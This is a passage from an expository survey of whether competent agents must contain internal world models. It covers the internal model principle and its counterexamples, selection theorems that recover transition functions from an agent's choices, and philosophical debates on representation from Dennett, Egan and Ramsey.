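|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A single choice, made with access to the state; the outcome has the least possible entropy | Deterministic change over time; perfect regulation; feedback condition; detectability. The linear version requires robustness instead of assuming feedback |
| Sense of "model" | The action is a function of the system's state | The controller's states match the environment's one to one and change by a matching rule |
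| What is proved | Some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the state | In the abstract version, a settled controller runs in step with the environment without input from it. In the linear version, it can generate the signal that cancels the disturbance |
| Failure cases | A constant action counts as a model | Noise makes the controller keep reacting; systems that merely happen to run in step count as models; a small permitted error removes the need for an exact model |

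### The bicycle spring

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that even this stronger sense of "model" is far too weak. He is responding to psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite the two theorems as proof that brains or robots need internal models. Some of them mean a model that can simulate possible futures, and he argues that neither theorem supports the need for one.

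Thobani's main counterexample to the principle is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The terrain under the front wheel is the environment, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The terrain's state is its present height and the change in height at the next step. Regulation is perfect when the ground is level. Thobani stipulates that each change is half the one before, until a change is smaller than 0.1, after which the ground stays level. If the first change is 0.8, the rest are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

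Higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so each height produces a different spring length. The spring's state (its length and the change in its length) is therefore a one-to-one function of the terrain's state. Because the terrain follows a fixed rule, the spring's states follow a matching one. Regulation is perfect because the ground always levels out eventually. Detectability holds because the sequence of spring lengths determines the terrain's starting state. The feedback condition holds because the force on the spring does not change when the ground is level, so there is no error signal.

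Yet few people would say that the spring contains a model of the terrain. Thobani gives two reasons. First, the match between spring and terrain is a by-product of the ground pushing on the spring, and nothing uses it to predict the terrain or decide what the spring should do. Second, the spring can't stand in for the terrain. A rider who knew the right conversion could read the present height from the spring's length, but could not run the spring without the ground to find the next height, because all the spring's information comes from the ground moment by moment.

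### The rock on the beach

An obvious reply is to strengthen the feedback condition. Wonham's version requires only that one can calculate the controller's next state from its present state. The spring meets this condition because the terrain is predictable, even though the terrain moves the spring. One could instead require that the environment has no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect, which would rule out the spring.

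Thobani objects that people who cite the principle would have to check that their own cases meet the stronger condition, which they have not generally done. More seriously, some trivial systems meet it too. A system needs only a clock that never repeats a state and a part that permanently records the environment's starting state.

His example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. Later waves have no effect on it. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which serves as the clock. The rock's states can be sorted into two groups. Counting the first wave as time 0, one group contains "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time", and the other contains the remaining combinations. The rock is in the first group whenever the wave is high and in the second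 whenever it is low, so the groups match the waves one to one and change in step with them.

The same construction works for any environment with a fixed rule, because the starting state and the time together determine the present state. But whoever sorts the controller's states into groups has to know what the environment does. Thobani argues that one could not generally use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and assigning each to a group would take an infinite list. This seems too strong for the waves, where a short rule about odd and even times is enough. The argument is stronger for a complicated environment, where the only way to sort the states may be to work out the environment's history step by step. The person doing the sorting would then be supplying the model. Li and colleagues guard against this by insisting on simple reading functions.

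### Usable predictions

Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions about the thing it models, and that an agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its behaviour. A one-to-one map is not enough, because such maps are easy to find. The map must also help explain why the agent succeeds at some task. He adds that a model may also need to run for a while without input from the thing it models, but he thinks requiring complete independence would be too strict.

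By this standard, his objection is much stronger against the abstract principle than against the linear one. The abstract theorem puts everything that happens into α, with no separate place for the controller's actions, so a rock that does nothing can qualify. The linear theorem requires the controller's output to cancel the disturbance. In the cooling example, the room would drift from its target without the oscillator. The oscillator also runs without input, so if someone cuts the wire from the thermometer once the room has settled, it keeps cancelling the oven's heat, and in the ideal case the room stays at its target. By contrast, a suspension spring taken off the bicycle provides no information about the road ahead.

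One can still say that the oscillator predicts very little and makes no predictions about actions the controller might take. Thobani's requirement does not specify how much prediction is enough, and some cognitive scientists would reject it altogether. He notes that enactivists think a model can consist in the way an organism behaves, without representing anything, and replies that they then need some other way to exclude trivial cases. One could also accept that springs and rocks have models, but then the word would be of little use in an alignment argument, because a system could have a model without there being anything inside it worth looking for.

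### Information or structure

The abstract principle supports a fairly strong version of the information claim. Once the controller has settled, its state determines the environment's state, and its own rule matches the environment's rule. Conant and Ashby's theorem guarantees neither. But the abstract principle doesn't support the structure claim, because it doesn't cover interventions. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Each meets the conditions for being a model of the other, but moving the hands of one doesn't change the other. A match that holds only as long as nobody interferes is not a structure that one could edit with predictable effects.

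The linear version comes closer. If someone changes the integrator's total from −1 to −2, the controller cools the room as if the oven gave off twice the heat, until new errors correct the total. If someone changes both 4s in the oscillator to 5s, the controller can cancel swings of frequency 5 but no longer those of frequency 4. The first edit changes what the controller represents about the disturbance's present state, and the second changes what it represents about the disturbance's dynamics. Both edits have the effects that the structure claim requires. However, these controllers were designed so that the part generating the signal is easy to identify. The theorem guarantees that the controller can generate the right signal, but not that the generator is in one easily recognised place.

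The linear principle therefore supports a structure claim only about the signal needed to cancel the disturbance. It doesn't support the planning claim, because the oscillator never compares possible actions.

### As a selection theorem

The robust linear version has the form of a selection theorem, because it shows that perfect regulation over a range of plants requires an internal generator of the right signals. Biologists already use the principle this way. According to Bin and colleagues, it helps them decide what to look for in organisms that adapt to changes in their surroundings, such as bacteria that adjust to a new concentration of a chemical attractant. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* proves a version better suited to this purpose. It assumes that the system's output reflects sudden changes in its input, and doesn't require robustness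 or a division into plant and controller. Under this assumption, a system that adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a subsystem that can generate all of them.

The abstract version does much worse. It assumes autonomy, which concerns how the controller works, not how well it performs, and many capable systems lack it. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* adds that the theorem covers only the good states, and only once the system has reached them. An agent that steers the world from bad states to good ones presumably has to represent some of the bad ones too. The post concludes that the principle's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour. Wonham says the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence", and leaves learning and adaptation open.

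Even the linear version's conclusion holds only when the error is exactly zero. A proportional controller with a gain of 999 keeps the room within 0.001 degrees of its target without an integrator. Training usually leaves some error, so we can't infer from a very small error that a system contains a model.

The inference could be partly rescued by limiting the gain, as noise and the power of real equipment often do. Suppose the immediate response to an error can't have a gain above 9. A controller can still get the error down to about 0.001 if it adds a leaky integrator, whose total drains away at a rate of 1.6% per unit of time:

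dw/dt = −0.016w − 16x

This is an approximate model of a constant disturbance, and it gives approximately perfect regulation. A useful selection theorem would have to generalize this trade-off by relating how far a system's performance falls short of the best possible to how much the system must represent about its environment.

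## Selection theorems: what competence forces an agent to know

Several theorems from the past three years relate an agent's regret to how much it must know about its environment. They belong to a research programme that John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed for AI alignment. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent a selection process will tend to produce in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. The argument from such theorems has two premises and a conclusion:

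1. Training selects systems that perform well on a wide class of tasks.
2. Any system that performs well on those tasks has a certain internal structure, such as a world model.
3. Therefore trained systems will have that structure, and people can know this before they look inside.

Much of the conclusion's appeal is that it would hold for any architecture. A reviewer of Wentworth's post compares selection theorems to the proof that any program that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons, whatever machine runs it. Wentworth also thinks that people who want to interpret a system can't choose the form its contents take. For example, if a system's prediction has two peaks, a tool that reports a single best estimate will mislead its users.

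The first premise is only roughly true, since training rewards performance on the tasks it includes and rarely produces an optimal system. Most of the mathematical work concerns the second premise. The best-known older results are the coherence theorems, which derive a utility function from the requirement that nobody can exploit an agent's choices. The same reviewer objects that these theorems assume complete and unchanging preferences, which people and financial markets don't have, and doubts that every important AI system will be an agent at all. The newer theorems avoid the objection about preferences because they assume only a level of performance.

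### From behaviour to structure

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* examines Scott Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The usual counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every input, like the table of first moves for the ring of five rooms. The answer matters for safety because, as *Behavior versus structure* points out, good behaviour on some inputs may not generalise to others, while agent-like structure produces agent-like behaviour on new inputs.

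One reply is that lookup tables get too big. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that a table grows with its number of entries even under the most efficient encoding, so a program that computes the same function is eventually shorter. A system smaller than the table it would need can't be that table. This reply correctly rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't show that the remaining candidates have a world model. Many of them may use shortcuts that work on most inputs.

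Another reply is that filling in the table may have required an agent with the right structure. But then the structure may be in the process that produced the table and not in the table. For a trained network, that process is training, and people who want to find or edit a world model need it to be in the network.

A selection theorem could also be probabilistic, showing that training hardly ever finds systems that perform well without a world model, even if a few such systems exist. Proving this would require knowing which systems training finds easily. The theorems below instead assume that an agent is competent and derive what must be true of it, so they apply equally to an agent that someone wrote by hand.

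### How choices reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. It is a deterministic *goal-conditioned policy*, which maps each history and goal to a single action.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. They can also specify the action to take there. A longer goal requires the agent to achieve several of these subgoals in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also give the agent alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is competent, its choice shows something about which option is more likely to work.

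The proof uses either-or goals that isolate a single transition probability. Suppose the door from room 1 to room 2 in the ring sticks, so a push from room 1 opens it with probability P. An observer can estimate P by giving an agent in room 4 a goal with two options, each involving ten tries at the sticky door. The agent must either go first to room 5 and then get through the door at most k times, or go first to room 3 and then get through it more than k times. The first move only commits the agent to one option. If P is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

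| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | room 3 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | room 3 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | room 3 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | room 5 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | room 5 |

The observer asks about each k in turn and notes where the agent's first move changes. An optimal agent's first move changes at the median number of successes, here 3. The observer can conclude that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36, because any other value would put the change elsewhere. The agent never has to push the door, since the observer needs only its first moves.

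A less competent agent gives a less precise answer. If its failure rate is at most δ, it can choose the worse option only when that option is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the better one. With δ = 0.5, the agent might change its first move at 2, 3 or 4.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the observer the whole transition function. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure covers the remaining case by deriving the environment from a policy and its goals. The observer must be able to name the states and actions, because the procedure takes them as inputs.

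### How accurate the recovered model is

Each try adds two subgoals, one to reach the right state and take the action, and one for the outcome. The first move adds one more, so m tries make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. Let P̂ be the observer's estimate of P. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on all goals up to depth n, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and an agent with no regret, the bound at a depth of 51 (25 tries) is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent with a failure rate of 0.75 may achieve its goals only a quarter as often as the best policy would. This agent needs four times as many tries to reach the same bound, since a depth of 201 (100 tries) gives √(0.5/(200 × 0.25)) = 0.1.

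These bounds are loose because the proof of the general bound uses an inequality that holds for any distribution. The optimal agent with 25 tries must change its first move at 12 or 13, so dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The weaker agent with 100 tries must change its first move somewhere from 46 to 54, so the error is at most 0.04. Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and n is large.

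For any failure rate below 1, the error therefore becomes arbitrarily small as the depth increases, as long as the agent keeps to that failure rate on the deeper goals. An agent that often fails must still know a great deal if it can pursue long sequences of subgoals.

Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.02 even for an optimal agent, which is twice the probability. The chance of no successes in 25 tries is 78%, so the agent always bets on none and behaves as it would if success were impossible. An agent could therefore be excellent at all goals of this depth and know nothing about some unlikely disasters.

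The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses very few of them. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and testing each with 25 values of k takes 50,000 goals. A lookup table could easily store the agent's first move for each of these goals from a given starting state. A table covering every goal would be too large to build, because a single subgoal can be any set of state-action pairs, and 100 pairs have about 10³⁰ subsets. An agent that is competent at only the goals the proof uses could therefore be a lookup table, though in practice a generally competent agent could not.

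### Agents with one-step goals or a single reward

An agent that cares only about the next state need not know any transition probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy implies no bound on any single probability. If all the actions available in a state have the same effect, and this is true of every state, then every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value.

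The agent's choices may still carry information. As in the chain of five states, an agent that goes left when either direction would do shows that p_L is at least as large as p_R, although each value could still be anything from 0 to 1. If the observer initially treated all pairs of values as equally likely, the choice rules out half of them and so provides one bit of information.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) generalises this calculation to agents that maximise a single reward function. Suppose an environment has N states and m actions, and an observer considers all transition functions equally likely. The observer then gains N log₂ m bits about the environment by learning which deterministic policy is optimal. There are mᴺ such policies, and exactly one is optimal in almost every environment. Relabelling the actions in each state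 turns any policy into any other, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum or a long-run average.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, a very small part of the transition function, which takes 1,900 independent numbers to specify. Competence at one task therefore guarantees some information about dynamics, but far less than the transition function that Richens and colleagues recover from competence at many tasks.

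### A test on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The experiment tested whether low average regret would be enough.

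For goals with a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Deeper goals reduced the error more for well-trained agents. Between depths of 10 and 600, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those trained on 500, probably because the procedure can't recover what an agent never learned. An agent trained on 10,000 steps has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, which is enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 to within about 0.04. Most of the error that remains at great depth is therefore probably in the agent's own estimates.

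However, the agents in this experiment were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The recovery procedure used only their choices, so the test does show that the procedure works on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. But the test provides no evidence that agents built without a model develop one.

### Competence when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, vary the environment and keep the goal fixed. They show that an agent which adapts to a wide enough range of changes must have learned which variables cause which.

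Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have an infection. Fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Missing an infection is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, so treatment is worthwhile if the chance of infection is above 20%. A patient with a fever has a 79% chance of infection and one without has a 5% chance, so an agent should treat only those with a fever.

Now suppose everyone takes a drug that suppresses fever. Since infection causes fever, 30% of patients are still infected, and the agent should treat everyone. If instead fever caused infection, suppressing it would lower the infection rate to 5%, and the agent should treat no one. The original statistics are the same in both cases, so an agent that decides correctly after the change must have got the causal direction right.

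Richens and Everitt recover the probabilities by mixing interventions, much as the later paper varies k. Suppose the agent can't see who has a fever, and an intervention cures all patients with probability q and otherwise does nothing. The chance of infection is then 0.3(1 − q), and the agent should stop treating when this falls to 0.2, at q = 1/3. An observer who knows the costs and sees the agent's decision change at q = 1/3 can calculate the original 30% chance of infection.

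For optimal agents, the method recovers the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence utility, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent has a small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to that regret, and the method may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

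The assumptions are strong. The agent has to cope with every mixture of a large class of interventions, and in the idealised setting it is told which intervention has happened. Its decisions can't affect the environment in ways that matter to its utility. This last condition allows diagnosis and prediction but excludes most of what people call acting in the world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

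Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within a single time step. An agent that knows the transition function can plan optimally for any goal, but this function is almost always compatible with either variable causing the other. If someone intervened on Y, the agent might not know whether to expect X to change.

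Neither kind of competence guarantees knowledge of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose each of two buttons lights a lamp half the time. The transition function gives these two probabilities but doesn't determine whether a lamp that lit for one button would also have lit for the other. One hidden coin toss might govern both buttons, or each button might have its own. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves in general that one can't recover such counterfactuals from the transition function alone, even if the agent is optimal on all the test goals.

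### Average regret and chance

Richens and colleagues require a bounded failure rate on every goal and a policy without randomness. Their experiment suggests that the first requirement may be stricter than necessary. The second is more important than it looks. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose its first move towards the sticky door, then does its best at the option it has chosen. It succeeds half the time on every test goal, so its failure rate is never above 0.5, but we can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

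Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise and concludes that they can't use randomness to avoid learning about their environment. The coin-tosser shows that a result based on these test goals alone could hold only for agents with a failure rate below one half.

Nayebi handles randomness by treating each either-or goal as a bet. If the two options have success chances of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that picks the wrong one with probability w has a failure rate of 0.75w. An agent with a failure rate of 0.05 therefore picks the wrong option less than 7% of the time. When the chances are nearly equal, an agent can choose wrongly half the time and still have a failure rate near zero, so a low failure rate is little evidence that it knows which option is better.

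By averaging over all the bets, Nayebi recovers an approximate transition function from agents whose regret is low only on average. His guarantee is weaker in one respect, since part of the error remains however deep the goals are, whereas in the earlier theorem greater depth can compensate for any failure rate below 1. That remaining error is always larger than the average regret. For the coin-tosser, his procedure estimates every probability as 0.5, and the bound correctly guarantees no greater accuracy.

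### Hidden states

An agent that can't see the whole state has to act on what it has observed. Its choices reflect an average over the hidden states that could have produced those observations, and different hidden mechanisms can lead to identical choices.

Suppose an agent must bet on whether an old engine will start. It should bet on "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 80%, so we can't tell from its bet which chance is right. Nayebi proves that there are pairs of environments in which an optimal agent makes the same choice on every such bet, although the probabilities differ. He then solves this problem by letting the agent choose between betting on the engine and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lotteries' chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, an agent that thinks the engine has an 80% chance of starting will prefer the engine to the first eight lotteries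 and the last two lotteries to the engine. With these ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the probability inferred from the agent's choices is at most 0.05.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume instead that an observer can restart the episode, and so can recreate the same history and question the agent about it repeatedly. They conclude that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its observations. The resets needn't be exact. Accepting situations close to the intended one adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

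Both results concern the agent's future observations. If two accounts of how an engine works inside predict the same observations whatever anyone does to the engine, neither theorem can show that the agent has one rather than the other.

### What the agent must remember

An agent often needs a memory when some states are hidden, and Yamin and colleagues study what that memory must contain. Their agent is not told which environment it is in. Suppose it may start in either of two buildings. It has to pass through an identical hall in both, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both buildings, its memory on reaching the hall must usually differ between them, because nothing in the hall indicates which way to go.

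The theorem says how much the memories must differ. Let ε be the agent's shortfall in value, g the cost of a wrong turn in the hall, ρ the smallest chance that a sufficiently good agent reaches the hall at the relevant time, and γᵗ the discount on rewards received then. If these are the same for both buildings, the distance between the two distributions of memory states is at least

1 − 2ε / (ργᵗg)

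The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If ε = 0.04, g = 0.5, ρ = 1 and γᵗ = 0.8, the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who could read the memory and knew its distribution in each building could then tell two equally likely buildings apart at least 90% of the time.

This applies only if the buildings require different actions. If the exits were on the same side and the buildings differed in some other way, the agent could forget which one it was in. Nayebi proves a similar result for agents with low average regret, and adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish two situations if its goals never depend on the difference. Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem has the same limit, but it assumes an optimal regulator with the smallest sufficient memory, and these newer results need neither assumption.

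An agent that knows which building it is in may still know little about how the building works. Yamin and colleagues show that one can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory if it contains enough to estimate each action's value for a further set of goals, which act as probes of what happens next. But this second theorem assumes that the memory is adequate for the probes, rather than deriving this from the agent's success at its original goals.

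### Which claim the theorems support

All of these theorems support a version of the information claim, but they differ in what the information is about and where it is.

| Result | Competence assumed | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Bounded failure rate on all goals up to a given depth | The transition function, from the policy |
| *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* | Optimal for one reward function | N log₂ m bits about the transition function, from the policy |
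| Richens and Everitt | Low regret under many known interventions | A causal model of what influences utility, from the policies for each intervention |
| Nayebi | Low average regret on a range of bets | The transition function or predicted observations, from the policy; some distinctions between histories, from the memory |
| Goyal and Yadav | Optimal on a rich class of goals, with resets | A model of the observations, from the policy |
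| Yamin and colleagues | Nearly optimal in several unidentified environments | Which environment the agent is in, where this changes the right action, from the memory |

None of the theorems establishes the structure claim, because information in a policy need not be in any one place. Richens and colleagues say that a world model must be encoded in the activations of any sufficiently capable agent, since the policy is a function of those activations. This is true only if it refers to the activations across many goals. When the observer asks about the sticky door, each answer is a choice between two moves, and the observer can infer the probability only from the point at which the answers change. A network could give all the right answers without representing 0.3 on any single run.

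The memory theorems come closer, because they place the information in a particular part of the agent. But they assume that part from the start and don't divide it further. Nayebi derives what he calls informational modularity when the tests fall into separate blocks. This means the memory must keep the distinctions each block depends on, but the agent could still store them all in a single code that mixes them together. He also proves that two agents with minimal memories must distinguish the same histories, though they can label them differently. As with the farmer's nine marks for rain and wind, someone who wanted to edit one fact would still need to know what the labels stand for.

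The planning claim is even harder to establish, because every theorem here starts from an agent's behavior, and the three agents in the ring of rooms behaved identically although only one of them planned. Richens and colleagues therefore claim to have shown only that the policy contains a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They are right that any training method that produces a general agent must give it the information in a world model, but a model-free method could do so by training a policy that never runs a model on candidate actions.

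Limiting a system's size doesn't guarantee that it will plan. A small system can't store an answer for every goal, but it may be able to calculate the answers with a simple rule. In the ring of five rooms, the agent can subtract its present room number from the destination number and add 5 if the result is negative. If the answer is 1 or 2, it goes towards the next higher number, and if the answer is 3 or 4, it goes the other way. This rule gives the shortest route for all twenty trips without listing the doors or comparing routes, and it is shorter than a list of doors with a search procedure.

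A large building with an irregular layout may have no such formula, and the shortest program that finds every route could well be a map with a search procedure. But searching takes time at every decision, while a system that has stored more answers can act immediately. Whether training produces a planner therefore depends on how it trades memory against computation, and the theorems don't limit either.

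## World models as an observer's description

The selection theorems let an observer calculate a model of the environment from an agent's policy. They don't settle whether the model belongs to the agent or only to the observer. The deflationary reading is that it belongs only to the observer. This reading has at least three versions, which differ in what someone examining the agent's internals could expect to find.

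The most sceptical view is that the model exists only in the observer's description. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, attributes a view like this about beliefs to Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is "only in the eyes of the beholders". Dennett's own, milder view is that observers can choose whether to describe a system as having beliefs, but the description picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, takes the internal mechanism to be real and treats only its content (what its parts represent) as a "gloss" that theorists add for their own purposes. Realists about representation make a stronger claim, that what a representation represents must affect how the system works.

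### Patterns and compression

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. He illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with varying amounts of noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is shorter if there are few exceptions. With enough noise, the list of exceptions makes this description as long as listing every dot. Dennett says the pattern is then gone, even if the same program printed all the pictures.

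The same test works for agents. Suppose an agent moves around a building with 100 rooms and three doors in each. A table of its first move on every trip from one room to another has 9,900 entries and takes about 15,700 bits. A list of the 150 doors takes about 1,840 bits, and an instruction to follow the shortest route adds little. If 5% of the agent's moves were wrong, listing the exceptions would bring the total to about 8,900 bits, still much shorter than the table. "It knows the map and takes the shortest route" therefore describes a real pattern in the agent's behaviour.

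This is true whether the agent searches a map or looks up its moves in the table. Dennett expects this because he thinks a system can follow a well-designed rule without containing it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without encoding them.

The test also doesn't always select a single description. One observer might say that the agent has an accurate map but occasionally misuses it, and another that it correctly follows a slightly wrong map. Dennett argues that two such descriptions can both predict well over the long run yet differ on important cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Looking inside the agent might show which description is right if it contained a list of doors and a separate search procedure, but not if it contained only the table.

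A common worry is that Dennett's approach counts too many things as intentional systems. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), his early view counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will behave rationally. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes to exclude thermostats by allowing talk of beliefs and desires only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. Talk of a thermostat's beliefs doesn't do this, because its behaviour already has a short mechanical description.

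### Real mechanisms with optional content

Egan explains her view with a machine that adds. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into causally relevant structures, which she calls *vehicles*. A second mapping assigns numbers to the vehicles, so that the states assigned 2 and 3 cause the state assigned 5. She considers the vehicles as real as genes, which biologists also identify by grouping physical structures according to what they cause.

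What a vehicle represents depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. A state in a frog's brain makes its tongue shoot out, and philosophers have variously taken the state to represent a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks someone studying the frog's place in its environment would probably choose "fly", while someone studying its visual system might prefer "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made a mistake on the first description but not on the second. In her view, the causal mechanism and what its states normally correlate with are enough to explain why the frog usually catches food.

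Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that researchers can't find the vehicles without assigning content. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with a variable they think it represents, then revise their ideas about the activity and its content together. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that these variables are objective facts that help determine content but are not content themselves. A provisional label may help someone discover a structure without being an essential property of it. The dispute matters because, as Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, if content determined which computation a system performs, and content were a gloss, then the computation would be partly a gloss too.

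Egan's reply seems right about a finished explanation, and Mace and Roskies concede that a complete theory might not need content. Their objection is stronger when applied to unfinished research, where choosing a different variable could lead people to pick out different parts of the same system.

### The realist demand

In *Representation reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state must do to count as a representation. According to a review of the book, one must explain both what determines the state's content and how the state serves as a representation. Ramsey calls the second task the *job description challenge*. He thinks most of the states that cognitive scientists call representations don't meet it. As Sprevak summarises the argument, researchers could redescribe these states as causal relays or dispositions and continue their work much as before.

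The governor on a steam engine is a disputed case. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms rises and closes a valve, which slows the engine down. The angle of the arms tracks the speed and helps control it, but Ramsey denies that it represents the speed. He is more favourable to *structural representations*, which resemble what they represent in the way a map does. His example is a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because its rudder follows a groove of the same shape.

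It is hard to stop this criterion from counting too many things as representations. Egan reports one critic's objection that by Ramsey's standard a key represents a lock, and she notes that a given structure is likely to resemble any number of things. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that even the most demanding account of what structural representations do also fits some simple detectors, which Ramsey does not count as representations. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that the notion of structural representation can both answer those who want to eliminate representations and exclude the trivial cases.

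Another approach adds a condition about function. Roughly, a state means "cat" if its natural function is to indicate cats. Egan counts Nicholas Shea's account among theories of this kind, and objects that functions are often as indeterminate as the contents they are supposed to fix, as with the frog. Ward (2026) proposes the condition that states that direct behaviour must not be tied to particular behaviours. An entry in a route table would fail because it produces only one move, while a stored destination that can lead to many different routes might pass.

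The structure claim is weaker than Ramsey's requirement because it doesn't require content itself to be a cause, or each part to have exactly one correct interpretation.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) include the observer in the mathematics. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator, such as a thermostat, as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors.

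The theorem begins with two coupled machines, an agent and an environment. The agent has a set of states X, a rule r(x) for its action in each state, and a rule u(x, s) for its next state after a sensor reading s. The environment has a set of states Y and a rule e(y, a) for its next state and the sensor reading, given its current state y and the agent's action a.

Suppose the thermostat has two states, on and off. At each step the room warms by 1 °C if the heater is on and cools by 1 °C if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 24 °C or above and "mild" in between. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a hot one turns it off, and a mild one leaves it unchanged.

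The observer next chooses a *good set*, G, of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. Here G contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 25 °C, the range that Virgo and colleagues suggest for a thermostat. The system can start in G and still leave it. For example, if the thermostat is on at 25 °C, the room reaches 26 °C before the heater goes off. The agent counts as a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, R, a non-empty part of G that the system never leaves once inside. The largest regulating set in this example pairs "on" with 19 to 24 °C and "off" with 20 to 25 °C.

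An *interpretation map*, ψ, then assigns a belief to each state of the agent:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the temperature is between 19 and 24 °C, and when it is off, between 20 and 25 °C.

These beliefs have to change as a reasoner's would. Suppose someone knows only that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action a and then receives reading s. The possible next states are

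update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}

The agent's next belief must include all of these possibilities. It may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the reasoner to forget:

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The thermostat meets this condition for every state and reading.

| State | Belief before | Reading | What a reasoner could conclude | Next state and belief |
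|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19–24 °C | cold | 20 °C | on, 19–24 °C |
| On | 19–24 °C | mild | 21–23 °C | on, 19–24 °C |
| On | 19–24 °C | hot | 24–25 °C | off, 20–25 °C |
| Off | 20–25 °C | cold | 19–20 °C | on, 19–24 °C |
| Off | 20–25 °C | mild | 21–23 °C | off, 20–25 °C |
| Off | 20–25 °C | hot | 24 °C | off, 20–25 °C |

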